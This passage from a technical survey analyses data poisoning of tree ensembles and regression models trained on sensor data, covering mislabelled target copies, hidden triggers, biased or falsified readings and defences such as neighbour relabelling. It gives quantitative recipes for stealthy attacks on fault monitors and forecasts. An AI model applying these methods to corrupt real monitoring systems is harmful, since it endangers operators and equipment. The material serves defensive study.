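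A tree that did not draw the copy classifies the window much as before, so the result depends on how many trees drew it. Each tree does so with a probability of about 63%. In a forest of 100 trees, the expected number is 63 and the standard deviation is about 5. The attack should fail if 50 trees or fewer drew the copy, which has a probability of about 0.5% under the binomial distribution.

These figures come from the sampling rule, not an experiment. They assume that every tree without the copy votes correctly, which favours the defender. If 10% of those trees already vote "normal", the attack's chance of failure drops below 0.1%.

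One record injected into the phone dataset's 7,352 training windows would be a poisoning rate of 0.014%. Growing more trees would help the attacker. A forest of 15 trees would resist the injected copy about 14% of the time, because chance has more effect with so few trees, while a forest of 500 would almost never resist it.

### What weakens a copy

The 63% comes from drawing as many records as the table contains. Some forests draw fewer. If each tree's sample has s × n draws from a table of n records, and the attacker has put in b copies, the share of trees with at least one copy is

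1 − (1 − b/n)^(sn) ≈ 1 − e^(−bs)

| Copies | Full-size samples (s = 1) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 39% | 18% |
| 3 | 95% | 78% | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 71% | 39% |

The copies lose their majority when bs falls below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A single copy therefore fails if each sample is smaller than 69% of the table, but at s = 0.5 a second copy restores the attacker's 63%. Withstanding five copies would take samples below 14% of the table, and trees grown on so little data may be less accurate. (Some formal guarantees against poisoning rest on the same sampling probability.)

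Even then, borderline windows remain vulnerable. At s = 0.5, one injected copy gives the wrong class a majority if more than 18% of the trees trained without that copy already vote for that class.

Larger leaves dilute the copy in a different way. Suppose each leaf must hold at least L different records, and the window's leaf holds exactly L, all correctly labelled except for the copies. A bootstrap sample may repeat any of them, but on average it repeats the copies no more often than their neighbours. Averaged over the trees, the false label then gets a probability of about

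0.63 × b / L

for up to L copies. With L = 2, a single copy reaches only 32%. The attacker needs about 0.79L copies to win, which means four for leaves of five records and 40 for leaves of 50, the minimum in the forests of Ghosh and colleagues. Near the border between two classes the attacker needs fewer, since some of the neighbours already have the other label.

Genuine duplicates protect a record too. If the table holds g exact duplicates of the window with the true label, no split can separate them from the b false copies, so the false label gets an average share of b/(b + g) in their leaf. With one false copy and one genuine duplicate, the false label gets only 43% of the forest's total probability. Equal numbers of each give the two labels close to equal probability, so the attacker generally needs more false copies than there are genuine duplicates.

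How often this protection exists depends on the sensor. A thermometer that reports whole degrees produces the same row many times, but two windows of accelerometer data almost never match in all 561 features.

### One to five copies in thirty tables

Alparslan (2026) tested this attack in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. The paper is mainly about foundation models for tables, which are pretrained neural networks that read the labelled rows when making a prediction. Alparslan also ran the attack on three ordinary models with default settings: a random forest of 100 fully grown trees, CatBoost and logistic regression.

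The experiment used 30 public datasets with two classes and only numerical features, each limited to 3,000 rows. Alparslan divided each dataset into five parts and trained on four, so the largest training table had 2,400 rows. Alparslan selected up to five target rows per class from the remaining part. For each target, one to five mislabeled copies replaced randomly chosen training rows, which kept the table size constant. Alparslan retrained each of the three ordinary models from scratch for every target and every number of copies, close to 15,000 times per model.

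A control arm used the same copies in the same places, but with the true label. This separates the effect of the false label from any effect of adding copies to the table.

The table gives the average share of predictions that flipped, counting only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack:

| Wrong copies | Random forest | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 52% | 1.8% |
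| 2 | 99% | 80% | 3% |
| 3 | 99% | 93% | 5% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% | 9% |

In the control arm, no prediction flipped for any of the three. One wrong copy flipped 53% of predictions for one foundation model and 65% for the other, which put both between the forest and logistic regression.

The forest's result closely matches the derivation. The forest had classified 1,235 targets correctly, and adding one false copy of a target flipped the prediction for all but 16 of them. All 16 had genuine duplicates with the true label. In a table of banknote measurements, three targets had duplicates, and the most duplicated one had three. None of the three predictions changed with one or two false copies, two had flipped with three, and all had flipped with four.

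For the other 1,219 targets, the calculation predicts about six failures by chance, but there were none. This is probably because, as noted above, some of the trees without the copy were voting for the wrong class anyway.

A single copy among up to 2,400 rows changed logistic regression's predicted probability by a median of only 0.003, because logistic regression fits one weight per feature to the whole table. A fully grown forest is much more sensitive to a single error placed at the exact point being predicted, even though forests usually tolerate random label flips, which are scattered over the table, better than linear models do.

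The flip rates describe only these 30 tables. Alparslan collected 32 and kept those on which both foundation models separated the classes well, with an average AUC of at least 0.8. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random record of one class above a random record of the other. Most of the tables cover subjects such as credit, spam and house prices. The closest to sensor data holds electrode readings from a person's scalp, labelled by whether the eyes were open. On that table, one copy flipped all 45 of the forest's correct predictions and 49% of CatBoost's.

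An attack like this is hard to detect from overall performance. With the copies in place, the average AUC on the remaining test rows changed by at most 0.001, but Alparslan tabulates this only for the foundation models. A forest should behave similarly because the leaf containing the copy covers little of the data, although a single record can also change splits higher in a tree.

Exact copies are easy to find. Alparslan compared each incoming row with the training rows and caught every attacked target. On clean data, the check flagged 2% of rows on average, with none in most tables and 29% in one table of mammography results. The check would miss a copy with slightly altered values.

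For a sensor system, the harder requirement is knowing the target input in advance. A loan applicant knows every value in the application, whereas an attacker who wants a pump's failure to go unnoticed in March cannot know in January what the 128 readings in that window will be. The attack is best suited to cases where the attacker also controls the later input, for instance by playing back a stored recording.

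### Why boosted trees resist a single copy

Alparslan leaves the CatBoost result unexplained. The way boosting works suggests an explanation, which the following simplified calculation sets out.

In a forest, a tree that contains the mislabelled copy gives it a full vote. In boosting, each tree makes only a small correction, and the copy usually shares its leaf with other records. If the model gives every record in that leaf a 90% probability of the true class, the copy's residual is nine times as large as a correctly labelled neighbour's. Nine such neighbours cancel the copy's effect, and with more than nine the tree moves the prediction towards the true class.

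CatBoost's default trees are six levels deep, with up to 64 leaves. A leaf holds about 38 records on average in a table of 2,400 rows, and about seven in a table of 432. A single copy should therefore do more harm in small tables, and Alparslan's figures are consistent with this. In the five tables with fewer than 1,100 training rows, one copy flipped an average of 85% of CatBoost's predictions, compared with 46% in the other 25. The small tables may differ in other ways, so this is only rough confirmation.

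Even a copy alone in its leaf needs time. With an L2 penalty of λ, which shrinks the output of small leaves, b copies alone in a leaf change the log-odds of the true class in one round by about

−η × bP / (bP(1 − P) + λ)

where η is the learning rate and P the current probability of the true class. CatBoost's default for λ is 3. Starting from P = 90% with a learning rate of 0.03, one copy would need a leaf to itself in about 330 trees to bring the probability down to 50%. Two copies would need about 175, and three about 120. CatBoost builds 1,000 trees by default, so a copy often has enough rounds, and this fits the rise from 52% to 93% between one copy and three. Stopping earlier would leave fewer.

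XGBoost should be harder to turn with one copy, because of its default rule that the sum of P(1 − P) over a leaf must be at least 1. Suppose all the copy's neighbours in a leaf have the target's true class, with predicted probabilities P_i. Together they pull towards the truth with a strength of Σ(1 − P_i), which is at least ΣP_i(1 − P_i), and the rule makes that at least 1 − P(1 − P). The copy pulls the other way with a strength of P. The difference is

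1 − P(1 − P) − P = (1 − P)²

which is never negative. So no leaf of this kind can push the prediction towards the false label, however the tree splits the data. The guarantee breaks down with two copies, or if the leaf also contains genuine records of the other class. It also assumes two classes and training on all the rows. Alparslan did not include XGBoost, so the experiment does not test it.

### Filling a region or shifting the balance

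An attacker who doesn't know the target's exact values can inject many records near its likely values. Published measurements of bulk injection into tree ensembles are scarce, but simple counting can at least show how many records the attack would need.

If a region of the table holds k correctly labelled records, an attacker needs more than k injected ones to change its majority. Flipping labels takes only just over k/2 records, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a false one. But injection doesn't require access to the existing records, and the attacker can put every new record in the target region. In the phone dataset, outnumbering 40 windows takes 41 records, or 0.6% of the enlarged table. The number of injected records needed depends on how many records the region already holds and hardly at all on the size of the table.

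An attacker needs the fewest injected records to change a forest's predictions in regions with no training data. Suppose a monitor uses a single feature, vibration speed, and all the normal windows lie below 2 mm/s and all the faulty ones above 8 mm/s. A tree puts its threshold halfway, at about 5 mm/s. If the attacker injects one record labeled "normal" at 7.8 mm/s, the threshold moves to 7.9 mm/s in every tree whose bootstrap sample includes that record. That is about 63% of the trees, enough to win the vote, so the forest will classify a window at 7 mm/s as normal.

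For sensors, this may be a more realistic threat than the exact copy, because failures are rare and the training data often lacks readings just short of failure. When there are many features, the attacker has to make the record plausible in several columns at once, since trees that split on other columns may still detect the fault.

Injected records have little effect when they lie in regions of the feature space where no later readings fall. This may be why the fabricated outliers in the device-traffic study by Wulnye and colleagues barely affected their forest.

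Bulk injection can also shift the balance between classes without false labels. Suppose a table has 980 normal windows and 20 faulty ones, and an attacker adds 40 realistic, correctly labelled faulty windows, a poisoning rate of 3.8%. In a region where 30% of the genuine records were faults, faults now make up 56%, and the forest will start to raise false alarms there. Tripling the normal class to hide faults would take 1,960 records, or 66% of the enlarged table. In an unbalanced table, causing false alarms this way therefore takes far fewer injected records than causing missed faults.

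### Hidden triggers

An attacker who plants a backdoor trigger does not need to know the target in advance, because they can later add the trigger to any input they want the model to give the chosen label.

The white square that Khan and Abusager stamped on images covers nine of 784 pixels. Each split in their 100-tree forest is chosen from 28 random pixels, which include at least one of the nine about 28% of the time. Over ten splits in a row, that chance rises to 96%. A tree can therefore split on the square somewhere along nearly every path, and such a split scores well because every stamped training image has the same label.

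When 5% of the training images were stamped, the forest assigned 99.2% of stamped clothing images to the chosen class. When 10% or 20% were stamped, it assigned all of them to that class. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.7 points. Larger leaves would help little, since 5% of the training set is 400 images, enough to fill several leaves of 50.

Gradient-boosted trees are also vulnerable. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes an attack on XGBoost using five general tables, including census records, bank marketing and forest cover. Because XGBoost provides no gradient for designing the trigger, the researchers designed it on a neural network, then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table. The trigger adds a fixed amount to each feature and keeps the result within that feature's normal range. With 1% of records poisoned, the trigger succeeded on about 94% to 100%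 of inputs, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than about one percentage point.

The 99.9% success rate for the class "legitimate" is almost no evidence that the attack worked, because 99.8% of the transactions in the credit card table are legitimate. The attackers also optimised the trigger to push an unpoisoned network towards the chosen class, so it may partly work on an unpoisoned XGBoost too, and the success rates may overstate the effect of the poisoning.

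A cruder trigger in the same study avoids the second problem. It sets about 8% of the features to random values within their normal range. At a poisoning rate of 2%, it succeeded against XGBoost on at least 99.7% of inputs in all five tables. It slightly beat the optimised trigger on three tables and equalled it on the other two. The optimised trigger had a large advantage only against neural networks. For trees, a fixed combination of values that is rare in ordinary records seems to be enough to act as a trigger.

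*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) includes the missing comparison with a clean model. Its attack sets the first few features to a fixed value and changes the label:

| Dataset | Trigger success, clean model | Trigger success, poisoned model | Accuracy on clean test data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits (scanned digits) | 8.9% | 100% | 96.2%, 96.3% |
| Pendigits (pen positions) | 4.0% | 100% | 96.1%, 96.4% |
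| Letter (letter shapes) | 1.4% | 100% | 93.9%, 94.1% |
| Covertype (forest patches) | 47.8% | 100% | 78.4%, 78.3% |

Of these datasets, Pendigits is the closest to sensor data, because it records pen movements on a pressure-sensitive tablet. The trigger also reached a 100% success rate when the poisoned records arrived in a later update to a clean model, as they might in a system that keeps learning from new readings. Deleting the poisoned records reduced its success rate to between 3% and 10% on the first three datasets. The experiment shows that boosted trees can learn such a trigger, but the description of the attack gives no poisoning rate, so the minimum number of records needed is unknown.

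*Mitigating Label Flipping Attacks in Malicious URL Detectors Using Ensemble Trees* (Nowroozi, Jadalla and colleagues, 2024) uses "backdoor" to mean flipping 2% to 5% of the labels in a forest's training data, without a trigger, so its reported success rates of 50% to 65% are not comparable with those above.

### Triggers with true labels, and triggers in sensor readings

An attacker who cannot set labels has a harder task. If the records carrying the trigger really are normal, a tree can usually classify them as normal from their other features, so splitting on the trigger would not improve the classification.

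In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) attacked gradient-boosted trees and neural networks that classify network traffic. They built the trigger from features that already matter for the classification. The attacker has a small sample of similar data and ranks the features, either by querying the model or by computing Gini impurity or information gain on the sample. The attacker then looks for real connections that produce the values the trigger needs. Severi, Boboila and colleagues report that the attack works at poisoning rates as low as 0.1%.

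The attacker in this study can add traffic but cannot alter or remove existing traffic. Many of the features are sums, minimums and maximums over 30 seconds, so extra connections can raise a sum or a maximum but never lower it. Similar limits apply to sensor windows. Someone who taps a machine can raise the largest acceleration in a window but cannot easily cancel the existing vibration.

Summary features also affect how easily a tree can split on a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds a bump of 0.5 g to four of the 128 readings in a phone window. The mean rises by only 0.016 g, but the maximum can rise by the full 0.5 g, which a single threshold can detect. But ordinary walking may produce the same maximum, so a reliable trigger would need a combination of feature values that normal movement rarely produces. The trigger would also have to survive the noise filter, which removes vibration above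 20 Hz.

Researchers have tested triggers in physical signals mainly on neural networks. *TimeGuard* (2026) describes earlier attacks on classifiers of physiological and activity signals. *BadTime* (2025) lists seven attacks on deep models for time-series classification, including one that embeds triangular waves in the signal. *TrojanTime* (2025) compares random, fixed and power-line patterns on networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

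*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) comes closest to the phone example. Its attacker adds triggers to windows of accelerometer and gyroscope readings, but cannot influence training and only changes the inputs to a finished model, so this is an evasion attack. The results on tabular data suggest that a forest trained on window summaries would easily learn a trigger once the pattern reached the features. Experiments on tabular data cannot show how often a physical pattern would reach them.

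## Falsified sensor readings

An attacker who controls a sensor may be unable to change the labels. For example, someone can warm a temperature probe while the maintenance log still correctly records whether the machine was faulty. Classification trees withstand many attacks of this kind. Forecasting models are more vulnerable because the value they learn to predict is itself a sensor reading.

### One sensor, one false reading

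In a made-up example, a tree is trained on eight windows of data from a bearing's temperature sensor. The normal windows average 40, 42, 45 and 47 °C, and the faulty ones average 61, 64, 66 and 70 °C. The tree puts its threshold halfway between 47 and 61, at 54 °C. An attacker then raises the readings in the 40 °C window and leaves its "normal" label unchanged.

| False value | Thresholds in the new tree | Honest readings it gets wrong |
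|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | None |
| 58 | 59.5 | Faults between 54 and 59.5 |
| 71 | 54 and 70.5 | Faults above 70.5 |
| 5,000 | 54 and 2,535 | None in practice |

The first split stays at 54 °C whether the false value is 71 or 5,000, because the split depends only on which records lie on each side. A second split then isolates the false reading, at 70.5 °C if the value is 71 and at 2,535 °C if it is 5,000. The extreme value does less harm because no bearing in use reaches 2,535 °C, while a failing one may well pass 70.5 °C.

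Roy and Larocque (2010) point out in *Robustness of Random Forests for Regression* that any transformation preserving the order of a feature's values leaves a tree unchanged.

Models that use the size of a value have no such protection. A simple classifier might assign each window to the class with the nearer average temperature. The value 5,000 would raise the normal average from 43.5 to 1,283.5 °C, and the classifier would classify every reading below about 674 °C as faulty, including all the normal ones.

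Unaltered readings from other sensors also limit the damage. A window with a falsified temperature still has its true vibration reading, so a tree that splits on vibration will classify a hot, shaking bearing correctly.

### Three random attacks on measured values

Anisetti and colleagues tested three ways of altering feature values in the four tables they also used for label flips (molecules, Android malware, emails and retinal images). The first sets values to zero, the second replaces them with values typical of the opposite class, and the third replaces them with values outside the feature's valid range. The attacker picks 10% to 35% of the training records at random and alters 10% to 35% of the features in each.

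Replacing sensor readings with zeros lowered a single forest's accuracy by 0.16 points, averaged over all rates and tables. Values from the other class lowered it by 0.51 points and out-of-range values by 0.54. The drop was less than 5 points in every setting. Label flips lowered the same forests' accuracy by an average of 9.2 points.

This is partly because these attacks alter few values. At the highest rates, they target 35% of the features in 35% of the records, or about 12% of the table. Zeroing often changes nothing, because about 92% of the values in the malware table and 77% of those in the email table are already zero. At the highest rates, it would change roughly 1% of the malware values and 3% of the email values. Like the 5,000-degree reading, out-of-range values end up where no test record falls.

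A tree can switch to a different column when an attacker falsifies one, even if the false values come from the other class, which ought to make them the most deceptive. Suppose one column separates two equally common classes perfectly, which gives a Gini gain of 0.5. If the attacker replaces 35% of its values with values from the opposite class, each side of the split becomes a 65–35 mixture and the gain drops to 0.045. The tree will instead split on an untouched column that puts only 75% of each class on the correct side, because that column has a gain of 0.125.

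These results assume an attacker who chooses records and features at random, so they provide little evidence about one who targets the most useful sensor. None of the four tables contains readings from machines or the environment.

### When other features cannot help

If only one column, such as temperature, carries information about the fault, the tree can't compensate by splitting on another. A normal window given a faulty window's temperature is then indistinguishable from a faulty window mislabeled as normal, so the losses should resemble those from label flips. Label flips at a rate of 35% caused losses of 17 to 23 points in tests by Anisetti and colleagues.

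A table with hundreds of columns can depend on very few sensors. All 561 features in the phone dataset come from one accelerometer and one gyroscope. An attacker who falsifies the accelerometer's readings changes the means, standard deviations, correlations and frequency features computed from them, so none of these columns can replace another that has been corrupted.

Separate devices may not be independent either. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note that organisations typically buy such equipment from a few suppliers. Many devices therefore share the same weaknesses, and an attacker who can break into one can take over the others with little extra effort.

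In *Demonstrating Data Poisoning Attacks on ML Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs*, Maisuria, Ohsita and Murata (2024) assumed a weaker attacker, who controls some of the 13 sensors and actuators in one process of a water-treatment test plant and cannot see the rest. They trained a program to falsify the readings under the attacker's control. The target model produced lower anomaly scores as it learned from more falsified data. When they set the program to favour damage over concealment, the attack grew stronger but the model detected it. The experiment shows that partial control can be enough to poison a neural network, but it did not test tree ensembles.

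#### A small bias in one class

A steady bias can do more harm than large random errors if it affects only one class. Suppose a monitor's features include the humidity of a climate-controlled hall, which stays between 50% and 51% and is unrelated to faults. An attacker adds 2 percentage points to the humidity reading during every faulty window. Humidity above 51.5% now identifies every fault in the training data, and a tree that considers humidity will split on it rather than on any genuine feature that separates the classes imperfectly. Once the attacker stops, humidity no longer rises above 51% during faults, and those trees miss them all.

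How much this harms a forest depends on how many columns the attacker can bias. With nine features, each split is chosen from three random features by default, so humidity is available at the root of a third of the trees. The forest may therefore still work, although some of the other trees will use humidity further down. If the attacker biases four columns in the same way, at least one is available at 88% of the roots (1 − 10/84), and the forest will miss nearly every fault.

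Every falsified value in this example is plausible, every label is true, and accuracy on held-out records from the same period will be high. The attack resembles a hidden trigger, except that the attacker later removes the pattern instead of adding it. The attacker must know when faults occur, as would someone who controls a gateway and sees the alarms, or an operator who causes the faults on purpose in a test. The same bias could arise by accident if engineers recorded all the faulty windows on a day when one sensor was out of calibration.

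#### Malicious records that look normal

An attacker can also replace the measurements in malicious records with those of harmless ones and leave the "malicious" labels unchanged. If every feature matches, a tree cannot separate the two groups, and it will classify harmless readings as malicious wherever the disguised records outnumber the harmless ones. If only some features are disguised, the trees can use the others, which may be why the disguised traffic in the study by Wulnye and colleagues had little effect on their forest.

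### False in training, honest in use

In the humidity example, the harm begins when the false readings stop. A change of units is a simpler example of the same effect. Suppose an attacker reprograms the bearing sensor to report Fahrenheit throughout training. The conversion preserves the order of the readings, so the tree has the same structure as one trained on the correct readings, but its threshold is 129.2°F instead of 54°C.

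If the sensor keeps reporting Fahrenheit, the model makes no extra errors. But if an engineer notices the problem and repairs the sensor without retraining the model, the correct Celsius readings will all fall below 129.2, and the tree will classify every bearing as normal.

*Denoising random forests* (2017) reports that forests cope with noise in their training records but work poorly when the training data is clean and later readings are noisy. A corrupted value can fail a threshold test that the true value would have passed, sending the record to a leaf far from the correct one. In the paper's test with 25 shallow regression trees, errors rose rapidly as the noise in the test readings increased.

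The test set should match the attack. Clean test readings suit an attack that ends before the model goes into use. If the sensor stays compromised, researchers should falsify the test readings in the same way as the training readings and keep the true labels. Otherwise a harmless change of scale will appear to greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

### When the reading is the target

A regression tree predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and each leaf normally predicts the mean of its training targets. If an attacker changes one target by e in a leaf of m records, the prediction changes by

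e / m

Suppose a leaf holds five hourly loads of 48, 50, 51, 52 and 54 megawatts. Both the mean and the median are 51. If an attacker changes the 54 to 554, the mean rises to 151, while the median stays at 51. The attacker would have to falsify three of the five loads to move the median far.

The damage is local. *Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation* (2025) makes this point about a related kind of forest, which estimates how densely records are packed: an outlier affects a tree's estimate only at points in the same cell. For a regression tree with n training records, a leaf of m records covers about m/n of future readings, if these resemble the training data. The average absolute change over all predictions is then

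(m/n) × (e/m) = e/n

whatever the size of the leaf. The average squared change is e²/(nm), so larger leaves spread the same total error more thinly and avoid the worst individual mistakes.

A large false target also affects the splits. Regression trees usually choose the split that most reduces the squared error, which is often the one that separates the extreme record from the rest. In a fully grown tree, that record may end up alone in a leaf that predicts 554 megawatts for a narrow range of conditions. A minimum leaf size prevents this, but the false target then shifts the predictions for neighbouring records.

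#### Mean or median across the trees

A forest can also take the median of its trees' predictions instead of their mean. If a fifth of the trees put a new reading in a leaf that holds only the falsified record, the mean is wrong by 0.2e but the median changes little. If the new reading is identical to the falsified record, however, about 63% of the trees return the false target, so the mean is wrong by about 0.63e and the median by the full e. Exact repeats are rare in most sensor data, so the median is usually the safer choice.

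Roy and Larocque compared the two on simulated data with 500 training records, repeating each test 1,000 times. They corrupted 5% to 25% of the targets by shuffling them among records, adding 10 to each, or making their errors noisier. Ordinary errors had a standard deviation of 1. Adding 10 did by far the most harm. Errors in both directions partly cancel out in an average, but adding 10 to a quarter of the targets raises the average target by 2.5 everywhere. With noisier errors, the ordinary forest's mean squared error was at most 5.2% above that of the best method. On clean data, using the median raised the squared error by an average of only 1.4%.

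Some later methods reduce the influence of unusual targets. In *Forest-type Regression with General Losses and Robust Forest*, Li and Martin (2017) replaced the squared error with measures that give less weight to large errors. In *A residual-based approach for robust random forest regression*, Sage and Genschel (2021) reduced the weight of training targets far from the forest's predictions.

Electricity load forecasting offers a comparison using physical measurements. If an attacker cuts 40% of the historical loads by 90%, the average load falls by 36%. An ordinary linear regression trained on hourly data from a 2012 forecasting competition, with the loads altered this way, had an average error of 36.0%, compared with 8.6% for a linear regression that fits medians.

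The reported error for a regression forest under the same attack was even lower, at 5.7%, which is hard to explain. If the falsified hours were a random sample, a forest that averages its targets should also have forecast about 36% too low. The error could have stayed low if some feature, such as the date, allowed the trees to separate the falsified hours from the genuine ones. The forest's error was higher, at 7.2%, when the loads were only 20% too low, which is consistent with this explanation because small falsifications would be harder to separate. Without knowing why the error was so low, an operator should not count on the same protection.

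#### Boosting and squared error

Gradient boosting is less protected against false targets under squared error than against false labels under logarithmic loss, where the residual never exceeds 1. A target that is 500 megawatts too high leaves a residual of about 500. In a leaf of 20 records with a learning rate of 0.1, that record raises the prediction by 2.5 megawatts in the first round, and later trees continue to fit the remaining error.

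*Anomaly detection for machine learning redshifts applied to SDSS galaxies* (2015) describes the alternative, a loss that targets the median, for boosted trees trained on contaminated measurements of galaxies. This loss grows only in proportion to the error, so one extreme value has less influence. The 500-megawatt error then affects the fit no more than a 5-megawatt error would.

### Attacks designed for regression

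An attacker can choose which target values to falsify, while a random error may fall where it does little harm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) introduces an attack that needs only a small set of data similar to the training data and no knowledge of the model. The attack takes the records whose targets are closest to either end of the permitted range, keeps their features, and moves each target to the opposite end.

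One test of data poisoning used patient records for choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Adding 2% poisoned records raised the typical model's mean absolute error from 8.5 to 11.1, and about 21% fewer patients would have received an acceptable dose. The dataset has 59 contributors, so 2% is about one contributor's average share. The error of Huber regression, a linear method that limits the influence of large errors, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

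Müller and colleagues' explanation of why an older attack failed also applies to trees, although they did not test them. The older attack put poisoned records in the extreme corners of the feature space, where genuine records are rare. A flexible model can fit both the corners and the real data, as a tree does when it isolates a 5,000-degree reading. The new attack puts false targets among genuine records with the same features, so no split can reliably separate them. If an attacker with a poisoning rate of 2% puts every false record among the 5% of records with the highest targets, 2 of every 7 targets there are false. A leaf there would predict a mean that is too low by about 29% of the permitted range, but its median would stay near the truth.

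The closest published attack on physical readings alters the features instead. *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) uses 9,568 hourly records from a power plant to predict energy output from temperature, pressure, humidity and exhaust vacuum. The model keeps learning as new records arrive. The attack selects the records that the model predicts worst, then changes their features step by step in the direction that increases the model's error.

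With 20% of the records poisoned and output scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error rose from about 0.0037 to 0.04, which means the root mean squared error rose from about 6% to 20% of the range. Zhu and colleagues attacked a linear regression and tested no trees. Their method needs a gradient, which trees don't provide, and a linear model is more sensitive than trees to extreme feature values. The experiment shows that falsified plant readings can make a forecast much less accurate, but not how much they would affect a forest trained on the same table.

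*Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of threats to power grids, describes similar damage to load forecasts, which attackers could cause by altering the training loads, the temperatures or both, even with detectors in place.

#### Small errors in many records

Large errors are easy to find, so a careful attacker may prefer to make small ones in many records. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed an attack that balances damage against the risk of detection. They tested it against linear regression and neural networks, using data on loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of household appliances, but they did not test trees either.

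The stealthy records did less damage than unrestricted ones to an undefended model, but they got past most existing defences. One of these, TRIM, repeatedly retrains the model on the records it fits best. When enough poisoned records lie close to the genuine ones, the model shifts to fit them, and TRIM starts discarding genuine records. In an artificial example, this happened at a poisoning rate of about 24%, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned records. In several tests, using a defence gave worse predictions than using none. The team's own method, BayesClean, rejects records that lie too far from a prediction relative to the model's uncertainty. It did better than most others when poisoning rates exceeded 20% to 30%.

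Using the median of each leaf instead of the mean would not stop such an attack. Suppose the honest loads in a large leaf follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. If an attacker raises 30% of them by 10 megawatts, the mean rises by 3 megawatts and the median by only 0.57. If the attacker raises the same 30% by 1 megawatt, the mean rises by 0.30 and the median by 0.29.

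## Defences that repair the data or limit each record's influence

A defender can look for false records and correct or remove them before training, or train in a way that gives each record little influence. The second approach reduces accuracy somewhat even when nobody has attacked, but the defender doesn't have to decide which records are false.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

A popular repair gives each record the label that is most common among similar records. Paudice and colleagues proposed it for linear classifiers, and Calzavara and colleagues use this version:

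1. For each training record, find its N nearest neighbours, meaning the records whose measured values are most similar.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
3. If its share is above a threshold, such as 60%, give the record that label.
4. Repeat the whole pass several times if necessary.

Majority voting among neighbours works against scattered flips for the same reason as voting in a large leaf. Suppose all nine neighbours of a window truly belong to its class, and a simple majority decides. Under the binomial distribution, the chance that most of them carry a false label is 0.09% at a flip rate of 10%, 2% at 20% and 9.9% at 30%. One pass would therefore remove almost all the flips at the lowest rate and about two thirds at the highest.

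Relabelling also corrects a single mislabelled copy of a target, which would otherwise be enough to change an ordinary forest's prediction. Most of the copy's neighbours are genuine windows with the true label. If relabelling uses nine neighbours, the attacker needs six identical copies, so that each copy has five others, a majority, among its neighbours.

#### Relabelling with trusted records

Shahid and colleagues adapted the method to crowdsensing. They set aside 5% to 25% of the phone dataset's training windows as trusted data, such as an operator might collect in a laboratory with a video camera. Each window from the public then gets the most common label among its K nearest trusted windows, with K between 3 and 13. These are the accuracies in percent for K = 9:

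| Model | 1% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no repair | 92 | 80 | 45 | 27 |
| Random forest, relabelled | 92 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| XGBoost, no repair | 93 | 80 | 45 | 27 |
| XGBoost, relabelled | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 |

The rise from 27% to 88% probably exaggerates the benefit, because the unrepaired models did far worse than random flips can explain.

The relabelled results are also odd. The procedure as written takes each new label entirely from the trusted windows, so accuracy should be the same at every flip rate, but the forest's accuracy falls gradually from 92% to 88%. This would happen if the program had relabelled only the flipped windows. Nearest neighbours gave the right label more than 90% of the time, so relabelling 1% of the windows would add almost no errors, while relabelling 30% could add errors to nearly 3% of the table. A real operator doesn't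 know which windows are flipped and would have to relabel every window.

The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a forest trained on the trusted windows alone, which might do nearly as well if those windows are good enough to label all the others. The trusted windows came from the same training set as the untrusted ones, so they probably included the same volunteers. In a real crowdsensing project, the laboratory volunteers and the public would be different people, and their movements would match less closely.

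#### Where relabelling fails

Rare classes are the most obvious problem. If the trusted set holds only four windows of a particular pump failure, they can never be a majority of nine neighbours. Relabelling would change every genuine example of that failure to "normal", which an attacker might want.

Clustered label flips defeat the version without trusted data. If a dishonest volunteer submits an hour of walking labelled "standing", the nearest neighbours of each window are likely to be other windows from the same walk. These have the same false label, so the repair doesn't correct it. The repair may even relabel correctly labelled windows nearby as "standing". Trusted data prevents this if it includes similar walking.

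Relabelling also introduces errors into clean borderline records. In a region where 30% of the windows are faults, the chance that at least five of nine neighbours are faults is only 9.9%, so relabelling would reduce the apparent share of faults from 30% to about 10%. The majority class stays the same, so accuracy may not change, but an operator who inspects any machine with an estimated risk above 25% would no longer get an alarm. Shahid and colleagues found that all their models had trouble telling sitting from standing even on the original data, and relabelling is most likely to introduce errors for such similar activities.

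Finally, the method depends on a useful measure of distance. A feature with a large numerical range can dominate the distance unless the developers rescale the columns, and distances become less informative with hundreds of features. Removing columns might help the neighbour search, but it is a poor defence by itself because any false labels stay in the table. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that feature selection and reduction gave decision trees only marginal protection against label flips and backdoors.

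### SecureLearn

Paracha's defence, SecureLearn, combines relabelling with two other steps. It replaces a record's label when the leading alternative has at least 40% of the votes from seven neighbours, so three votes can be enough when there are three or more classes. It then deletes outliers, which are records more than three standard deviations from the dataset's mean. Finally, it uses the model's feature importance scores to choose slightly altered copies of records to add to the training set.

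Deleting outliers is risky for a fault monitor. Suppose 98% of a table's windows come from healthy pumps with an average vibration of 2 mm/s, and 2% come from failing pumps with an average of 12 mm/s. If each group has a standard deviation of 1 mm/s, the whole table has a mean of 2.2 mm/s and a standard deviation of about 1.7 mm/s. The average failing pump is nearly six standard deviations from the mean, so deleting outliers would remove almost every fault.

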